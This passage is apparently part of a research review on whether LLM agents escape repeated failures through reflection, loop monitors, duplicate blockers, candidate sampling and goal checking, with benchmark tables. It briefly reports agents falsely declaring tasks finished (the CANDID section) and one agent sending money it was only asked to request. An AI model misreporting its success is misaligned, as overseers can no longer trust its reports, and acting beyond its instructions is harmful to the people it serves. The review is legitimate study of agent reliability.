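The models in the original experiments are obsolete. The closest replication is in *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which compared Reflexion with a plain agent that got the same number of trials but no notes. Both agents shared the same first trial, so neither could get a luckier start.

They first tested GPT-4o mini as the actor on the original ALFWorld tasks and on 100 HotPotQA questions. The table gives the share of tasks solved by the end of each trial.

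| Trial | ALFWorld, plain retry | ALFWorld, Reflexion | HotPotQA, plain retry | HotPotQA, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7% | 56.7% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 64.2% | 68.7% | 42% | 43% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 76.1% | 44% | 46% |
| 4 | 70.9% | 76.1% | 47% | 48% |
| 5 | 71.6% | 76.1% | 50% | 49% |
| 6 | 74.6% | 76.1% | – | – |

Reflexion helped in the early trials, but in ALFWorld it stopped improving after the third trial. The plain agent kept improving and finished two tasks behind Reflexion. In the original 2023 experiments, the plain agent was the one that stopped improving. On HotPotQA, plain retries corrected 14 of 64 wrong answers here, but none in the original experiments.

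Reflexion and the plain agent solved similar numbers of ALFWorld tasks, but Reflexion solved 15 that the plain agent missed, and the plain agent solved 13 that Reflexion missed. A reflection can evidently lead an agent away from a solution it would otherwise have found.

Bai and colleagues also ran versions in which the scaffold hid the reflections before randomly chosen trials, and checked how often the agent repeated the complete action sequence of an earlier failed trial. In ALFWorld it did so in 37.6% of trials when it couldn't see its reflections and in 10.9% when it could. In HotPotQA the figures were 20.0% and 4.9%. Because the trials were chosen at random, this is fairly good evidence that reflections reduce exact repetition between trials.

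Across all versions, none of the 461 exact repeats of a sequence succeeded, and changed sequences succeeded only 19.5% of the time in ALFWorld and 6.0% in HotPotQA. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) likewise found that reflection in small code-writing models made near-identical retries less common but did not beat starting afresh.

#### Three models from 2026

For their main comparison, Bai and colleagues tested three newer models, with extended reasoning turned off, on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small web tasks such as logging in or booking a flight. Each agent had six trials.

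| Model | MiniWoB, plain retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, plain retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

Only GPT-5.4 nano's 16-point gain on WebShop is clearly larger than chance would explain, with a 95% interval from 8 to 25 points. The original method had failed on WebShop, so that limit doesn't hold for every model. The comparison does favor Reflexion in one way, because it matches the number of trials but not the number of tokens. On WebShop, the agents with reflections used between two and nearly four times as many tokens as the plain ones.

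Even GPT-5.4 nano sometimes repeated a failed action. Asked for kosher sea salt, it bought the wrong product in the first trial, then reopened and bought the same product in each of the next five, with its reflections in the context every time. Bai and colleagues chose this case to contrast Reflexion with their own method, VEX². After each failure, VEX² has the model list alternative plans and divide the remaining trials among them. On the same request, VEX² tried other products and succeeded in the fourth trial.

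Over all 100 WebShop requests, VEX² solved 61%, 56% and 58% with the three models, in the order of the table. It beat Reflexion clearly with two models, but by only one request with GPT-5.4 nano. This supports the view that Reflexion explores too little, although VEX² also differs in other ways, such as reading the complete action records of all failed trials.

### Reasoning models

*Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) compared ReAct and Reflexion on 55 tasks from each of several benchmarks. Some of the models tested were reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before they answer. The table shows the share of tasks solved with ReAct and then with up to five rounds of Reflexion. It leaves out two reasoning models that did poorly.

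| Model | Reasoning model? | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 84% → 91% | 71% → 87% | 27% → 33% |
| GPT-4o | No | 89% → 98% | 82% → 98% | 29% → 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 95% → 96% | 71% → 84% | 31% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 84% → 96% | 78% → 98% | 44% → 55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 89% → 100% | 76% → 87% | 31% → 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | 78% → 95% | 76% → 95% | 31% → 38% |

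Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning models gain less from Reflexion, perhaps because they already reflect on their own. This fits their planning tests, where DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had little room to improve, but not the three agent benchmarks in the table. In ALFWorld, the reasoning models gained about 13 points on average and the other models about 6, and in WebShop and HotPotQA the average gains were nearly equal. Zhou and colleagues also report that the reasoning models came close to their best scores within one or two rounds, while the others often needed four or five.

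These gains can't be credited to reflection, because no agent without reflection was given the same number of attempts. The same ambiguity applies to *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026), where an 8-billion-parameter model with Reflexion solved 66.1% of ALFWorld tasks in one attempt and 80.7% in three. In Bai and colleagues' tests, retrying without reflection raised the ALFWorld score by nearly 18 points.

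*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did include a control. The study had 12 GPT, Claude and Gemini models, all at medium reasoning effort, write programs that solve planning problems with a prescribed algorithm. A program failed if it crashed, gave a poor solution, or didn't use the prescribed algorithm. A language-model judge read the code to check which algorithm it used.

The 12 models failed 119 of 972 first attempts. Cheng and colleagues continued each failed case in two ways. In one, the model started over without any record of the failure. In the other, the same model, in a separate call, read the failed program, its output and any comments from the judge, and wrote advice. The model then tried again with this advice and the failed program. Reflection solved 94 of the 119 cases on the second attempt, compared with 67 for starting over. By the tenth attempt, the totals were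 117 and 110.

Much of reflection's early advantage came from Claude Sonnet 5 often labeling a solution optimal without having proved it, which the judge counted as a failure. On one task, it made the same unproven claim in all ten fresh attempts because it got no feedback that the claim was the problem. If such claims don't count as failures, reflection's lead on the second attempt shrinks from 27 cases to 8.

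Reflection worked best when the feedback identified the fault. When the judge rejected a program's method and explained why, the next attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the models were told only that their solution wasn't good enough, 25 of 64 attempts succeeded. GPT-6 Luna, which mostly got this less specific feedback when it failed, solved 75 of its 81 tasks within three attempts with reflection and 76 without it.

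The control agents started over without seeing the judge's comments or their old program, so the advantage may come from that information and not from the written reflection. To isolate the effect of the reflection, Cheng and colleagues would have had to give both groups the program and the comments, and let only one group write a diagnosis.

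## Does intervening in the middle of an episode stop the repetition?

A scaffold can easily block a repeated action, but the agent may still not choose a useful one. Reminders and self-critique made no measurable difference to a small model. Stronger coding agents solved more tasks when a monitor deleted their looping steps, although the comparison gave the monitor an advantage. Three other models also solved more tasks with a method that looks for a missing prerequisite, such as a login, and has the agent deal with it first.

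Reflexion waits until a trial has failed and then resets the environment. With a remedy that acts during the run, the agent has to continue from the state its earlier actions produced, often with a history full of repeated actions.

### Reminders, self-critique and randomness

Chen and colleagues tested six controls on Qwen3-8B, using 300 CodeGym tasks and a scaffold that summarised the history. Three take effect only after a stuck detector fires: the model writes a critique of its own behaviour before acting, the scaffold adds a reminder, or the scaffold ends the run. Two change how the model picks tokens: a temperature of 0.7 makes its choices more random, and a repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. The sixth, a duplicate blocker, prevents any call the agent has already made from running again.

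| Control | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Self-critique when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Reminder when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| End the run when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
| Repetition penalty | 65.7% | 29.0% | 16.9 |
| Duplicate blocker | 46.7%* | 25.3% | 14.7 |

*Includes repeated calls that the blocker refused to run.

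Each control ran only once, so differences of one or two points could be chance. The loop rate is also a poor test of a control that waits for a detector. A run counts as looping from its first repeat, and the agent has presumably repeated itself by the time the detector fires, so even a control that prevented every later repeat would barely lower the rate. But the critique and the reminder showed no benefit on the other measures either, since the agent took about as many steps as before and solved slightly fewer tasks.

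With more randomness or a repetition penalty, the agent looped in more runs but also solved about four percentage points more of its tasks. It took about two more steps per task, so it may have kept trying for longer, with more chances both to repeat itself and to find the answer. A repetition penalty may also discourage useful new calls, because they can share most of their tokens with failed ones.

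### Refusing to run a repeated call

When the agent repeats a call, the duplicate blocker returns the earlier result with a warning. Only 5.7% of runs contained a loop among the calls that ran, so the blocker worked as intended. But the agent still proposed repeating a call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. These figures exceed the loop rate because they include repeats that might have returned something new. The average number of such proposals per task fell only from 5.3 to 4.8.

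The blocker didn't save computation either. The model still had to write out each call before the scaffold could refuse it, and it used slightly more tokens per task than without the blocker.

Blocking still makes sense where a repeat would do harm, such as sending a payment twice. But the blocker can't detect whether a repeated call would return something new, a drawback that hardly shows in CodeGym. In the shopping-cart run, it would stop the agent from rerunning the tests after the repair and return the old test failure instead.

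### Deleting the looping step

Liu and colleagues built a monitor for SWE-agent that draws on the wasteful patterns they had found in its logs. The monitor keeps a graph of the agent's actions and applies fixed rules after each step, so it needs no extra calls to a model. It looks for three problems:

- *Cycles*: the agent returns to an action it has already taken without making progress.
- *Plan violations*: the agent skips a stage of the work, for example by submitting a fix without testing it.
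- *Stagnation*: the agent stays in one stage too long, for example by taking five navigation steps without an edit.

When the monitor detects a cycle, it removes the current thought, action and observation from the history. In their place, the agent gets a short message asking it to summarise the failing behaviour and "choose one decisive next step". The monitor treats plan violations the same way but leaves stagnating steps in place and adds advice after them. (Another passage of the paper says that the monitor never removes inefficient steps, but the description of the tested version says that it does remove cycles.)

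Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on the 86 tasks where the agent's problems had persisted across repeated runs.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Devstral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 17 | 23 | 46 |
| Solved, without → with monitor | 11.8% → 35.3% | 8.7% → 21.7% | 10.9% → 17.8% |
| Runs with cycles | 100% → 5.9% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 8.9% |
| Runs with plan violations | 52.9% → 17.6% | 73.9% → 17.4% | 37.0% → 8.9% |
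| Average steps | 38.1 → 26.6 | 41.4 → 28.3 | 99.5 → 39.6 |

With the monitor, the share of runs with cycles (oscillation) fell by more than 90 percentage points for every model, and the share of solved tasks rose by 6.9 to 23.5 points. The agents solved 19 tasks with the monitor and 9 without it.

The scoring favoured the monitor. Liu and colleagues ran the untreated agent on each task several times and counted the task as solved only if every run with the persistent problem succeeded, whereas the monitored agent had to succeed only once. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed in two out of two runs only 9% of the time and in three out of three less than 3% of the time. The rule makes no difference if a task always turns out the same way, but it could account for the whole improvement if outcomes vary a lot from run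 to run.

The fall in oscillation may also overstate the monitor's effect. The rate without the monitor is 100% because Liu and colleagues selected tasks where oscillation kept recurring, and a fresh run without the monitor would probably have avoided it sometimes. The monitor also updates its graph when it deletes a step, so the final record probably omits many of the repeats the agent proposed. The duplicate blocker would have looked equally successful if Chen and colleagues had counted only the calls that ran. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the monitored agents tried to repeat themselves.

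Besides breaking cycles, the monitor kept agents from submitting untested fixes, which may explain some of the additional solved tasks.

### Why did the monitor help when reminders didn't?

If the monitor's benefit is real, there are several possible reasons why Chen and colleagues saw nothing similar.

One possible explanation is that Qwen3-8B is too small to turn a comment into a better action. The two DeepSeek models are far larger, and Devstral Small has 24 billion parameters. Devstral gained the least from the monitor, which fits this explanation, but the evidence is weak because it solved only three more tasks with the monitor than without it.

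The tasks also differ. An agent that can't apply an edit has an obvious alternative, opening the file. In CodeGym the useful alternative is often less obvious, such as when the agent had to mark a server as visited before searching again. CodeGym's scaffold also summarises old messages, so a reminder may not stay in the agent's context for long.

Selection probably explains less. Chen and colleagues' averages include the many runs that never looped, which a reminder couldn't have helped. Including those runs would make a benefit look smaller, but wouldn't turn it into a small loss.

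The interventions differ in what they do with the repeated step. A reminder leaves all the repeats in the context, where the model may continue the pattern. The monitor removes the latest repeat but keeps the first attempt and its result, so the agent can still see what failed. The duplicate blocker also prevents the repeat from running, but it leaves the call in the context and answers it with a warning. It didn't raise the share of solved tasks.

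An experiment could separate these explanations by freezing runs when a detector fires, then continuing each one in four ways: with no intervention, with a comment added, with the looping step deleted, and with both changes. It would need to test a small and a large model on both kinds of task, with the same number of continuations for every version. The researchers would measure average success and count every repeat the agent proposed, including the deleted ones. They would also have to switch off the monitor's rule about untested fixes. The version with deletion alone would need some randomness in the model's output, because a model that always picks its most probable output would write the same step again from the same context.

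### Choosing from several candidate actions

Lee and Choi found that written feedback often failed with a larger model too. They added a loop breaker to Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on OSWorld's desktop tasks. When the loop breaker detected a loop, it added a note to the prompt, listing what to avoid and suggesting another direction. The agent repeated the exact action anyway in 61.5% of cases. In one run, the agent kept trying to turn on a switch, and the note only restated the instruction to turn it on.

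Their own system, CANDID, lets the scaffold rule out the repeat:

1. A rule flags a proposed action if it would be the third similar one within a short stretch, such as a third click on nearly the same spot.
2. The model, without seeing the rule's evidence, confirms that the run is stuck.
3. The model writes four candidate actions from the same screen, with more randomness than usual and a note about what to avoid.
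4. The scaffold removes candidates that match the loop, along with duplicates, invalid actions and claims to be finished.
5. If several candidates remain, the model chooses one. If none remain, the agent takes the action it had originally proposed.

A second part of CANDID deals with false claims of success. When the agent declares the task done, the scaffold samples more actions and ends the run only if the agent also declares the task done in all of them.

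| Method | Tasks solved on OSWorld |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 35.3% |
| Written guidance after every step | 33.3% |
| Written loop breaker | 37.0% |
| CANDID | 38.8% |
| Choosing from candidates at every step | 23.5% |

The written loop breaker helped a little, despite the repeats that followed it. CANDID helped more, but not necessarily because it broke loops better. With a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, Lee and Choi used only CANDID's loop-breaking part, which raised the share of solved tasks by 2.0 points, about as much as the written loop breaker had with the larger model. With OpenCUA-7B, they used only the check on claims of success, which raised the share by 3.8 points. Breaking loops also led the larger model to make more false claims of success, so that model needed both parts.

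In 83.9% of cases, all four candidates were the same kind of action, such as clicks in different places. Some candidates did offer a different method. For example, when the agent kept pressing Ctrl+V with an empty clipboard, one candidate was to type the web address instead. But the agent solved only 26 of the 174 tasks in which CANDID replaced at least one looping action. Most of the 174 tasks were hard, so the low success rate doesn't mean the replacements were bad, but avoiding the repeat was not enough to solve most of them.

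Intervening too soon can also reduce the benefit. When the rule triggered on the second similar action instead of the third, Qwen3-VL-8B lost almost all of its gain, perhaps because the scaffold interrupted reasonable repeats.

#### Forcing a change of method

Lee and Choi modelled their written loop breaker on a stricter one in *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which works at three levels. If the same action leaves the screen unchanged twice, the agent has to switch to another way of interacting, for example from the mouse to a keyboard shortcut. If the screen stays the same for three observations, the agent has to change its overall strategy, for example by editing a file with a program instead of going through menus. A separate call to the model reviews the recent trajectory and can put the repeated action on a blacklist. This review has to catch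 an agent that alternates between two screens, because the other two rules compare only consecutive steps.

Lee and Choi suggest that written feedback works well with large proprietary models, but Han and colleagues' results give little evidence that it helps such models solve more tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the loop breaker lowered success on OSWorld only from 71.67% to 71.63%. With Gemini 3 Flash, which looped more often, the loop breaker nearly halved the number of wasted steps. Adding it to another desktop agent, CoAct-1, raised success by 0.93 points on part of the benchmark. A strong model may rarely get stuck in a simple loop, so a loop breaker would have few failures to prevent.

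### Checking the goal before every action

Some methods intervene before an agent starts repeating itself. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) changes what an agent writes before each action. A ReAct agent usually writes what it plans to do next, while a ReflAct agent first describes its current state in relation to the goal, for example that it is at cabinet 2 and has found the spray bottle it needs to put on the toilet.

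Kim and colleagues change the thought because it strongly influences the action. In ALFWorld, they measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's choice of action, which is higher when the choice is less certain. Writing a thought first lowered the entropy from 1.23 to 0.30. A misleading thought can therefore outweigh the history. In one run, a ReAct agent looking for a bar of soap put a soap bottle back in cabinet 1, then decided to search cabinet 1 and got stuck in a loop. When they had it reflect on its state and goal at that point instead, it went elsewhere and succeeded.

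ReflAct raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate in ALFWorld from 29.1% to 60.5% and GPT-4o's from 85.1% to 93.3%. The gains were smaller in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school experiments. Kim and colleagues also rewrote the worked example in the prompt to include reflections, so the instruction alone may not explain the gains. We also can't tell from success rates how many tasks were solved because the agent avoided loops.

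### Looking for what is missing

An agent may keep failing because it skipped a step that its action depends on, in which case changing the action slightly won't help. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, VBL, that tries to find the missing step. VBL keeps a stack of goals, with the original task at the bottom and the current subgoal on top.

The model checks whether the top goal still serves the task and whether the agent can attempt it now. It does this when the goal becomes active, after a failure, and after an important change in the environment. If a step is missing, the scaffold puts it on top of the stack, and the agent works on it first. If the goal no longer serves the task, the scaffold drops it and returns to the one below.

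After two failures in a row on the same goal, the model also has to choose one of four diagnoses, each of which leads to a fixed response:

| Diagnosis | Response |
|---|---|
| A prerequisite is missing | Add it as a new goal |
| The task was broken down badly | Return to the goal below |
| The error is temporary | Try again, up to a limit |
| The current path can't succeed | Mark it as failed and return to the goal below |

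In an ordinary reflection, the model can propose a new approach and then continue as before. In VBL, a diagnosis can change the goal that the agent reads before its next action. However, returning to an earlier goal doesn't undo what the agent has already done in the environment, such as sending a payment.

Liu, Kang and colleagues compared VBL with ReAct and ReflAct on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and AppWorld. In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps. The AppWorld figures below are for its harder set of tasks.

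| Model | Benchmark | ReAct | ReflAct | VBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | AppWorld | 8.6% | 13.2% | 30.7% |
| | ALFWorld | 81.3% | 86.6% | 87.3% |
| | ScienceWorld | 33.2% | 37.0% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4o | AppWorld | 30.2% | 28.5% | 31.7% |
| | ALFWorld | 85.1% | 93.3% | 94.8% |
| | ScienceWorld | 50.7% | 51.7% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | AppWorld | 56.1% | 48.7% | 60.0% |
| | ALFWorld | 84.3% | 86.6% | 94.8% |
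| | ScienceWorld | 57.8% | 66.4% | 71.6% |

ReflAct beat ReAct with all three models in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but did worse with two of them in AppWorld. In one AppWorld run with Qwen3.5-9B, the ReflAct agent was supposed to request $13 from a contact but sent her the money instead.

One AppWorld case shows how VBL can stop a strategy-level repeat. The agent had to settle a shared dinner bill, but the phone and payment apps rejected its calls because it hadn't logged in. The ReAct agent alternated between unauthorised calls, badly formatted login attempts and documentation searches until it ran out of steps. With VBL, the first rejection triggered a check, the scaffold added logging in as a goal, and the agent completed the task. A detector that looks for identical calls might have missed much of the ReAct agent's behaviour, and refusing identical calls wouldn't have logged the agent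 in.

VBL's largest gain came with a prompt suited to this kind of failure. For the overall task in AppWorld, the verification prompt tells the model to check only for a missing login. The ReAct agent also had login instructions, but nothing prompted it to check for a login at the right moment. The method may help less when no one can predict what will be missing.

VBL also used about twice as many tokens as ReAct on the harder AppWorld tasks with Qwen3.5-9B. Two ReAct attempts would have used about as many tokens, but at ReAct's success rate they would have solved at most about 17% of the tasks, so the extra tokens can't explain the whole gain. In ScienceWorld, VBL used 2.4 times as many tokens as ReAct for a smaller relative gain, and a second ReAct attempt might have done about as well.

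The extra structure can also lower the success rate. When Liu, Kang and colleagues removed the diagnosis from VBL but kept the rest, GPT-4o solved 39.3% of the easier AppWorld tasks, compared with 48.8% for plain ReAct. They didn't measure how often agents repeated themselves, so apart from individual cases, the evidence for VBL is about task success, not repetition.

### Ending the run early

If nothing gets the agent out of a loop, the scaffold can at least end the run to save compute. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025), for example, explores when to do this in embodied environments. However, stopping early also ends some runs in which the agent would have recovered.

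In Chen and colleagues' test, ending the run when the detector fired cut steps by 13% but also lowered the share of solved tasks from 25.1% to 21.7%. That is a loss of roughly one in seven successes, though some of it could be due to chance.

Stopping runs at the first loop would probably prevent more successes with stronger models, because a larger share of their looping runs succeed. With summarised histories, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of the runs that contained a loop, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% and Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 41%.

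A higher threshold would reduce this loss, because an agent that has repeated an edit only twice may still be about to open the file. The scaffold could also use the saved steps to start a new trial, which would clear the loop from the context. Chen and colleagues' control ended the run instead, so their result doesn't show how many of the lost tasks a restart would recover.

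## Does a reflection change the strategy or restate it?

A reflection can change an agent's strategy, most clearly when outside feedback identifies the fault. When the feedback is vague, models often criticise their own work and then make the same kind of mistake again. Much of the improvement that researchers have credited to reflection comes from giving the agent a second attempt.

### What counts as adapting

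An agent has adapted to a failure because of a reflection if:

- its next action differs from the failed one
- the diagnosis behind the new action is different too
- the change depends on what the reflection says

In the shopping-cart run, the action could change while the diagnosis stayed the same. Suppose that after step 4 the model writes that its search text is too long. In step 5 the agent shortens the text but still assumes that the variable is named `qty`. The Terminal-Bench agents that repaired the wrong problem also changed their actions but kept the same diagnosis, over many more steps.

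The diagnosis can also change for reasons unrelated to the reflection. Suppose the reflection contains only a promise to be more careful, and the agent then opens the file and finds the name `quantity`. Its diagnosis is now correct, but it might have opened the file without that reflection. To find out, a researcher would have to rerun the episode from step 4 with a different reflection and check whether the agent still opened the file.

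*ViCo* (2026), a paper on training models to write code that reproduces charts, puts this comparison into a formula:

A(rₜ) = Q(hₜ, rₜ) − (1/J) Σ Q(hₜ, r′ⱼ)

hₜ is the history so far, rₜ is the reflection the model wrote, and the J reflections r′ⱼ are others it could have written at the same point. Q is the average reward when the model continues from that history with a given reflection. If A is close to zero, the reflection did no better than the alternatives. The formula measures results, so it would miss a reflection that changed the strategy without improving the outcome.

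With eight alternatives and eight continuations of each, the comparison would need about 64 rounds of running code for a single training step, so *ViCo* compares each reflection with one neutral text instead.

An agent can adapt by making a small change. In an example from *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent called a chemistry tool and got an error about a missing parameter. It called the same tool again with a different argument and went on to solve the task.

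Acknowledging a failure isn't enough, since a model can notice a loop without leaving it, a distinction that MIRAGE-Bench's scoring only partly captures.

### Measuring change by wording

The simplest way to look for a change of strategy is to compare what the model writes from one step to the next. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on agent tests by government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from several countries. The exercise flagged reasoning as stagnant when the text of consecutive steps was more than 75% similar.

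A rule based on shared words can miss a repeated plan. Suppose an agent writes "The edit failed because the search text is wrong, so I will shorten it", and one step later, "My replacement did not match anything; a smaller snippet should work". Both sentences describe the same plan but have no words in common.

The rule can also flag a real correction. "The file uses the name qty, so I will search for qty" and "The file uses the name quantity, so I will search for quantity" share nine of their eleven distinct words, or 82%, but the change from "qty" to "quantity" is what repairs the program. An agent working through a list of files will also write similar thoughts at every step without being stuck.

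Even a good measure of changed wording wouldn't show why the model changed its plan. *Test-time Recursive Thinking* (2026) compared the strategies a model described in successive rounds of work on programming problems. The model switched strategy after 82% of its failures and 74% of its successes, without being told whether its solutions had passed the hidden tests. The paper interprets the difference as a sign that the model could judge how well it was doing. But the model switched almost as often after successes as after failures, so most of its switching had some other cause.

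### Eight models that repeated their mistakes

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested whether models avoid a mistake after writing about it. They asked eight models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to produce questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

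Each new question had to be clear, require only simple mathematics, and have a tempting wrong answer and a single correct one. It also couldn't copy a question already in the test. The models had to invent questions in half of the sessions and find existing trick questions from outside the test in the other half.

Each model wrote four questions in each of eight sessions, for a total of 256 questions across all models. Three language models judged the questions, and a question failed if any judge found that it broke a rule. The model that wrote the failed questions then had to explain each failure and write advice for itself. It made four separate second attempts at replacing them: one with its explanation, one with a list of keywords, one with step-by-step instructions, and one with no advice.

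On average, the share of valid questions rose from 0.230 to 0.441. But of 120 failures that the researchers had sorted into categories, 97 recurred in the same category. They also counted repeats among the second attempts that failed:

| Second attempt | Failed attempts | Failed in the same category as before |
|---|---|---|
| Bare retry | 143 | 127 (88.8%) |
| With instructions | 150 | 127 (84.7%) |
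| With an explanation | 128 | 108 (84.4%) |
| With keywords | 146 | 122 (83.6%) |
| All | 567 | 484 (85.4%) |

A written explanation lowered the share of repeated mistakes by only about four percentage points compared with no reflection, and the differences between the four versions could be due to chance. These percentages leave out successful second attempts. Since 197 questions were answered incorrectly at first and each got four second attempts, the 484 repeated mistakes make up about 61% of all second attempts.

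In one case, o4-mini proposed a riddle about a patch of lily pads that doubles in size. It mentioned the rule against copying but wrongly reasoned that the riddle, though widely known, was not part of the test. On its second attempt, it proposed the same riddle with the same justification.

#### How much repetition would chance produce?

A model can have a high rate of repeated mistakes without being stuck on one, because unrelated failures will often match if most failures are of the same kind. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated how often this would happen by shuffling the failure categories among second attempts of the same type. By chance alone, 74.69% of failed second attempts would have matched the original category (95% range: 72.13% to 77.25%). The observed rate was 85.36%, about 11 percentage points above chance.

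The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Two graduate students independently checked a fifth of the questions and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, which is moderate agreement. After they settled their differences, their labels agreed with the language models' labels to about the same degree (0.54). The categories are also broad. A model that copies one known riddle and then a different one has changed its output but still breaks the same rule.

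The experiment was a writing task in which the models ran no commands and received no error messages, so they had less to learn from than a coding agent whose edit fails. The results are more relevant to an agent that has to work out for itself why its solution isn't acceptable.

Weatherhead and colleagues also report that reasoning models gained less from reflection than other models did. However, the pass rates they give for each model show an average gain of about 22 points for both groups.

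### What a second attempt is worth

The pass rate nearly doubled even though the models kept making the same mistakes. The increase is partly because any model that sometimes succeeds is more likely to succeed in two attempts than in one.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails twice in a row 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so it solves the task within two attempts 51% of the time. Its success rate has risen by 21 points without any reflection. A third attempt raises it to 65.7%. Over k attempts, the chance of at least one success is

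1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the chance of success on a single attempt. A *resampling baseline* measures this effect by letting the model try again with the same budget and no reflection. A method that uses reflection has to beat this baseline to show that the reflection helped.

The baseline can't be calculated from the average success rate alone, because some tasks are harder than others. If a model always solves 30% of its tasks and never solves the rest, a second attempt gains nothing. In general, the gain from one more independent attempt is

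p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)

where p̄ is the average chance of success and Var(p) is its variance across tasks. With an average of 30%, the gain can be anywhere from 0 to 21 points, so researchers have to measure it by actually running the retries.

A rough version of this check makes the overall gain reported by Weatherhead and colleagues look smaller. The rise from 0.230 to 0.441 means that about 27% of second attempts succeeded, compared with 23% of first attempts. When the models had to invent questions, 13% of second attempts succeeded, compared with 17% of first attempts, so there is no sign that reflection helped. When they searched for existing questions, 44% of second attempts succeeded, compared with 29% of first attempts.

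Resampling at the original rate can't explain that increase. But even the bare retry indicated which answers to replace, and it did about as well overall as the keyword and instruction versions. The explanation version did best overall, though its advantage wasn't statistically significant for six of the eight models.

#### Self-correction without an answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied the related problem of whether a model can correct its reasoning without being told if its answer is wrong. Earlier experiments on self-correction, including Reflexion's, had used the correct answer to decide when the model should try again. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of self-correction with this help and then without it, leaving the model to decide whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct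 answers.

| Model | Test | First answer | With answer key | Without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| | HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| | HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with the answer key. Without it, the models replaced correct answers with wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones, so every score fell.

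The key also narrows the choices by ruling out wrong answers. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so someone who knows that one is wrong and gets two guesses among the other four will be right half the time. Random guessing would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reflecting. It would have raised GPT-4's score to 91%, higher than GPT-4 reached by reflecting.

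Huang and colleagues also compared a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote. With nine responses each, the debate got 83.0% of GSM8K questions right and the vote got 88.2%.

These models are long out of date, and newer ones may be better at judging their own answers. In practice, agents also get external feedback, such as error messages and test results, which Huang and colleagues deliberately excluded.

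#### Self-repair with test results

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, had models write a program, run it on the task's tests, explain the failure and write a repaired version. They compared this with writing the same number of new programs from scratch.

The result depended on how the budget was split between writing new programs and repairing them. On APPS, a set of programming problems, GPT-4 did 5% better than the baseline when it wrote ten programs and repaired each one once. When it wrote two programs and made ten repairs of each, it did 3% worse. Repeated repair of a bad program evidently wasted attempts that could have gone into a different approach.

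#### Reflection on multiple-choice and similar tests

Weatherhead and colleagues based their procedure on Matthew Renze and Erhan Guven's *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024), which found much larger gains from reflection. Renze and Guven used closed-ended tests, where each question has a single correct answer. They counted every correct first answer, then added the correct second answers to questions the model had missed, so a second attempt could not lower the score.

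The extra attempt can't entirely explain their result, because more detailed forms of reflection produced clearer gains than less active ones. Reflexion's ablation suggests the same on a small scale, since adding a written reflection raised the score by 8 points. Both results come from questions with a fixed answer, where learning that an answer is wrong narrows the choice. Weatherhead and colleagues suggest that reflection works in closed-ended tests because of this signal, which would explain why the bare retry did about as well as reflection in theirs.

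#### Web agents with equal numbers of retries

More recent evidence from web agents is more favourable. *RMSWeb* (2026) collected training data by rerunning more than 1,500 web tasks that an agent had failed. A teacher model guided the retries, and each task ended after two successes or five rounds. With reflection, 33.6% of tasks reached two successes, compared with 20.9% without it. Both versions had the same limit on retries, so extra attempts can't explain the difference. The result doesn't establish how the reflections helped, because the paper counted successes, not changes of strategy.

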